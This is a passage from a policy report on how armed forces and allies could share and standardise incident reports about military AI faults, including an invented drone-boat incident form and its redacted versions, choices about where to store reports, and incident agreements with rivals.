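The strongest objection to wide sharing is that it can cause more harm than the fault itself. A warning protects only allies that run the same software, but any government that receives it could leak it. Suppose the United States finds a fault in a classifier that four NATO allies also use. During the six months needed for a repair, each ally has a 10% chance of a serious accident, which a warning would halve. Each government warned has a 2% chance of leaking the warning, and a leak would let an enemy cause two serious losses. With these invented numbers, warning only the four allies would, on average, prevent slightly more harm than it causes, but also warning governments that don't use the classifier could reverse that.

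| Who receives the warning | Accidents prevented, on average | Chance of a leak | Losses from leaks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four allies that use the classifier | 0.2 | 8% | 0.16 |
| All 31 other NATO members | 0.2 | 47% | 0.93 |

On these assumptions, warning the four allies is only slightly better than staying silent, and warning the whole alliance is much worse, because the other 27 countries add to the danger without preventing any accidents.

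The benefit may be even smaller than it appears in the table, because allies cannot always act on a warning. Restarting a Patriot took about a minute, but retraining a classifier could take months, and a navy at war may have no replacement in the meantime. Its crews might then keep using the system with less confidence, while more people knew about its weakness.

Wide sharing could also reduce the number of honest reports. An operator may trust a national safety office but not 31 foreign ones, and a company may worry that some of those governments buy from its competitors. If people then write vaguer reports or none, allied governments will have less information to share, and even the country that found the fault could learn less than it would have without wide sharing.

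An allied government may also be replaced by a hostile one, and a country can't take back what it has already shared. The United States sold Iran nearly 80 F-14 fighters in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution a hostile government owned them. Even a friendly government may use a report for its own purposes, such as arguing for a domestic product over an American one or justifying its departure from a coalition. An enemy that obtained the report could publish it to encourage such uses.

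These are good reasons not to send every report to every ally, but they are weaker reasons to withhold a short warning from countries that run the same version. If the warning told crews what to avoid without explaining the cause, a leak might allow one serious loss instead of two. The expected losses from warning the four allies would then fall from 0.16 to 0.08, well below the 0.2 accidents prevented. An enemy may also discover the fault on its own by watching how the boats behave, and withholding the warning would then mainly keep allies from learning about it.

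The argument against sharing depends heavily on how long a repair takes. If a developer can replace the model within a week, a leaked warning soon loses most of its value to an enemy, but allies also gain little from hearing before the update arrives. If the fault takes a year to fix, the danger of a leak and the danger to crews who haven't been warned both last much longer. Officials would have to weigh these dangers for each fault, which requires knowing which allies run the affected version.

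## What a shared reporting standard would contain

A shared standard would set out who reports, which events count, who may read the reports and how each report identifies the software version. Officials can work out which allies to warn about a fault only if every report identifies the version in the same way. Wei and Heim sort these choices into seven dimensions, drawing on nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They began with 22 industries, and defence and weapons were among the 13 they left out. One condition for inclusion was public information about an industry's reporting systems, and armed forces would have trouble meeting it.

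### The design choices

The first two columns below come from Wei and Heim. The third is a suggestion for how an armed force might choose.

| Dimension | Options | Possible military choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with suspected crimes sent to a separate investigation |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Crews, contractors, developers and outsiders report to an office that does not buy or operate the system |
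| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, through one entry point |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm, with a separate channel for hazards |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for listed events, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or penalties | Sharing first, with limited disclosure |

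The type of incident is probably where a military differs most from a civilian regulator. Security and safety reports have traditionally gone to different bodies, partly because details of a security weakness help attackers, whereas safety lessons need to be shared widely. But if a drone boat leaves its assigned area, its operator may not know for days whether the software failed or an enemy broadcast false satellite-navigation signals. One office should therefore take both kinds of report and sort them later. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for civilians, who can report pollution, railway accidents or suspicious ships there. US cybersecurity reporting is instead split among 22 federal agencies, with at least 45 requirements, some of which overlap.

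Near misses would supply most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Hazards are conditions that could lead to an incident but have not yet, such as a flaw that a tester finds in a laboratory. They need their own reporting channel because testers and engineers usually find them, rather than crews.

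Armed forces can enforce participation in a reporting scheme more easily than civilian regulators can. NASA runs a confidential reporting programme for American railways, modelled on its aviation programme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A military can order its units to take part and write the same duty into contracts. It also needs voluntary reports and a promise of confidentiality, because it cannot order an operator to notice an error or be frank about it. Full anonymity would go too far, because investigators could not ask the sender any questions.

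The list of events that must be reported needs careful wording. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A military rule that exempted events "under operator control" could similarly exclude every error that an alert operator caught.

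Civilian schemes are unlikely to fill gaps in a military one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight civilian criteria on ten cases to see which cases would prompt an international response. A case of military AI targeting was excluded at the second criterion because the framework keeps existing exemptions for military use.

Two of the other criteria would be worth copying. One triggers an immediate response to a few kinds of event, such as a developer losing control of a model, even if nobody has been hurt. The other groups small events that share a root cause and judges them together, so five boats that each strayed a few hundred metres could get as much attention as one that strayed five kilometres. But Gomez and colleagues also found that a threshold fails if nobody holds the data it depends on. For example, a rule about passing within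 200 metres of another vessel would be useless if the boats did not record distances.

### Who reports, and what they include

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, CSET, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen reporting has similar problems, and the two main public databases that depend on it classify incidents differently.

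In a military version, units and contractors would have to report listed events. An operator or engineer who thought the official account had left something out could add a voluntary report. Citizen reports would also be useful because outsiders may be the only witnesses, for example when a drone boat nearly hits a fishing boat that the drone's operator never saw. Armed forces would be most tempted to drop these reports, since some would be mistaken and an enemy could plant others. A public form could ask for only the time, place and a description, which an analyst could check against the drone boat's logs.

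The following year, Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, again for CSET, listed nine components that a mandatory report should include:

- whether the event was an incident or a near miss
- the type of harm
- the technical and human factors behind it
- its severity, including how many people it affected and for how long
- technical documents on the system, the model and the training data
- the context, such as the system's purpose, the location and the existing safeguards
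- the people and organisations involved
- the response
- the ethical impact

Most of this would carry over to a military form, but some of it fits badly. One measure of severity is whether the people affected could challenge the system's output or opt out of it, which nobody near an armed drone can do. The technical documents describe the model in general, but an investigator also needs the exact version and settings in use at the time of the incident. The list also has no separate entries for the limits of the particular mission, the writer's confidence in the suspected cause, or which governments may read each part.

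### A worked example

The example report below is invented, and no government uses this form. It concerns a drone boat that left its assigned area without damaging anything. The boat's route software, written by a contractor, passes a boundary to an AI model from another company, and the model plans a course inside that boundary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Patrol boat, hull 12. Route software 4.2, installed February 20. Planning model R7. |
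| Approved limits | Stay inside the assigned area. Hold position if the satellite link fails. |
| What happened | On March 3 at 14:10 the link failed for 94 seconds and the route software restarted. Over the next 20 minutes the boat sailed 5 km past its eastern boundary, until the operator ordered it back. |
| Severity | No harm. Potentially serious, because the boat entered a shipping lane. |
| Suspected cause | After restarting, the software gave the model the boundary from the previous mission. |
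| Confidence | Moderate. The fault appeared in three of five simulator runs. False navigation signals remain possible. |
| Action taken | The unit saved the logs and a copy of the software. Operators now resend the boundary after every lost link. |

The form lists the model and software versions separately because the evidence suggests that the fault is in the contractor's software. If the suspected cause is right, the model, R7, planned a sensible course inside the wrong boundary. An ally that uses version 4.2 of the contractor's software might well have the fault even with a different model, but one that uses R7 with another company's route software would probably have nothing to fix.

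Confidence has its own line because first explanations are often wrong. Shore radar data could settle the remaining doubt in this case. If false signals had misled the boat, its log would show it inside the boundary while the radar showed it outside. But the unit should not wait for the radar data before reporting. Wei and Heim suggest a short early report that the sender can amend later, at least for severe incidents, and the same approach would suit this one.

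Different readers need different parts of the report:

| Reader | What the sender removes | What the reader still has |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | Nothing | Everything, including the operator's name and the mission |
| The service's safety office | The operator's name, which an interviewer keeps separately | The mission, exact track, logs and both versions |
| The contractor | The mission, hull number and true coordinates | Both versions, simulator results, and logs with positions measured from the boundary |
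| An ally that runs version 4.2 | The logs, date, place and simulator results | The version, trigger, effect, a test and a temporary remedy |
| The public | The versions, trigger and suspected cause | A boat left its area, nobody was hurt and a repair is under way |

The ally's version might read:

> Boats with route software 4.2 (export name 4.2E) may leave their assigned area after losing the satellite link for more than 90 seconds. To check a boat, moor it, cut the link for two minutes and compare the boundary it loads with the one you assigned. Repeat the test 15 times. Until a repair arrives, resend the boundary after every lost link.

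An allied navy could use this to check its own boats without learning where the American boat was or what it was doing. The 15 repetitions matter because the fault does not appear every time. It appeared in three of the five simulator runs, but that is a small sample. If the true rate were 20%, a faulty boat would pass all five tests about a third of the time, and it would take 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

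Small deletions could ruin the warning. An official might remove "90 seconds" because an enemy could learn from it how long to jam the link. Allied engineers might then cut the link for 30 seconds, see nothing wrong and clear a faulty boat. The Patriot office's warning about "very long run times" also left out the length of time. Removing the export name could be just as damaging, because the ally may not know its software as 4.2. As a compromise, the contractor could supply a test program that simulates the lost link and displays only "pass" or "fail". A skilled engineer could still work out the trigger, but a leaked memo would not reveal it.

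The drone boat is a fairly easy case because the fault has a clear trigger and a simple test. If a classifier failed in haze, the ally would need sample images or a precise description of the conditions, and the test would produce an error rate rather than a pass or fail. More of the useful information would then be sensitive.

The service could save time by writing the ally's version on the first day and marking it separately from the rest. American intelligence agencies do something similar with a "tear line", below which a secret report repeats its main points in a form that more people may read. Legal limits on release would still apply, but officials would need to clear one short paragraph instead of a whole file.

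The standard should also ask allies to reply even if they find nothing. If six boats pass, that is evidence about where the fault lies. Each country would need to report how many hours it ran each version, because three events in 1,000 hours are far more worrying than three in 100,000. Nobody could properly apply the pooling calculation to real reports without those hours.

### Where to keep the reports

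Allies could keep the reports in national databases that share a common format, in an allied office, or with a trusted third party.

National databases would be easiest to start with, because each government would keep control of its own secrets. The IAEA generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one, so the national system can filter out events of only local interest. CSET recommends a "federated" framework for American agencies, in which one authority sets minimum requirements and others adapt them. Allied governments have no such authority above them and would have to negotiate the minimum themselves.

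The main weakness of direct contacts is that nobody sees all the reports. If the Norwegian navy found the boundary fault, it would have to guess whom to ask about it. Five allies can manage with direct contacts because they form only ten pairs, but NATO's 32 members form 496, and some of those contacts would probably lapse.

One analyst at an allied office could read every report and notice when two countries had reported the same version. But the office would give spies a single place to steal from, and governments might send it only their least embarrassing reports. A NATO office would leave out Australia and Japan unless members made special arrangements.

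The office could reduce these risks by keeping an index instead of full reports. Each entry would contain only the software version, a code for the type of event and a contact in the country that reported it. A Norwegian officer who searched for version 4.2 would learn that the United States had an entry and could then ask for the ally's version of the report. The index would still be sensitive, since many entries under one software version would suggest a weak system.

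A third party could help when governments or companies do not trust each other, as NASA does for pilots and the FAA. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop on AI and international security held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research centre. Participants suggested a database of security incidents caused by general-purpose models, and compared a possible coordinating body to the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Other industries protect shared reports by anonymising data, encrypting it and using trusted third parties. Participants did not settle what would count as an incident or why anyone would take part.

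Neutrality alone does not attract reports, since NASA was as neutral towards railways as towards airlines and most railways still did not take part. Few governments would give secret logs to a private body, and a court might order that body to release them. A third party therefore seems best suited to collecting reports of unclassified faults that model developers find in their own tests, since competing companies may be reluctant to report to one another. For military reports, national databases with a small index shared among allies seem the most practical start. They would let allies find each other's warnings without first agreeing to pool their secrets.

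### Incidents with rivals

If the drone boat had strayed into a rival's waters instead of a shipping lane, the rival would need to find out quickly whether the boat was attacking, but would not need to know about the route software.

In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near other countries' forces, especially at sea and in the air. Countries could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and consult after an incident, perhaps through a hotline. The rules would govern outward behaviour, which other countries can observe even though they cannot inspect the code. For example, a rule might require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from any warship.

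Their main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, and committed the two navies to regular consultations. The two governments' 1971 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents is closer to incident reporting. It required each to notify the other immediately, even of an "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war, so neither side had to find the cause before sending a warning.

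The 1972 agreement does not clearly protect uncrewed craft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Detailed work on new rules is recent. Founders Pledge, which published *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether Horowitz and Scharre's idea was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then looked at possible measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

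An obvious objection is that a government could send a boat across a boundary to test its rival's reaction and then falsely blame the software. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a commander intended what an autonomous system did. A government could also hide a real malfunction because admitting it would reveal a weakness.

A claim of malfunction is more believable if the boat's owner gives something up to support it. Suppose the rival thinks that a deliberate crossing and an accidental one are equally likely. If the owner would blame the software either way, the rival learns nothing from the claim. But suppose the owner would keep all its similar boats in port after 80% of real accidents and only 20% of deliberate crossings. If the boats then stayed in port, the rival could lower its estimate of a deliberate crossing from 50% to 20%. Paying for damage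 or sharing the boat's track would also make the claim more believable. Each further "accident" in the same disputed waters would make it less so.

The agreement could also make the excuse less useful by holding each state responsible for its machines' behaviour regardless of the cause. An accidental crossing would then still be a breach that required a response, and intent would matter mainly for deciding how dangerous the situation was.

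Even a good agreement may fail when it is most needed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military refused the American defence secretary's hotline call. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, such measures sometimes seemed ineffective once a crisis was fully under way. They are more likely to help with a single stray boat in peacetime, before either side expects an attack.

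The two sides also need to understand each other's terms. The Brookings Institution, an American research centre, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Experts on each side wrote their own glossary so that each could see what the other meant by a term. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The definitions do not bind either government.

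The American glossary defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Read literally, that would include the drone boat's 94 seconds without a link, although many people would take the phrase to mean something much worse. Another entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", covers technical failures that set off a chain reaction governments cannot quickly stop. It also covers situations in which governments have little confidence that they can tell whether another side escalated intentionally, which is the difficulty when that side claims a malfunction.

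Official definitions can differ even more. The American glossary uses the definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, which includes weapons that an operator can stop. In a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks, China listed being impossible to stop as one of the basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. An armed drone boat that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order could therefore meet the American definition and not the Chinese one.

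A notice to a rival should therefore describe the event without using these terms. "An unarmed boat left its area without orders at 14:10, and we are recalling it" would be easier to translate and much less alarming than "we have lost control of an autonomous system".
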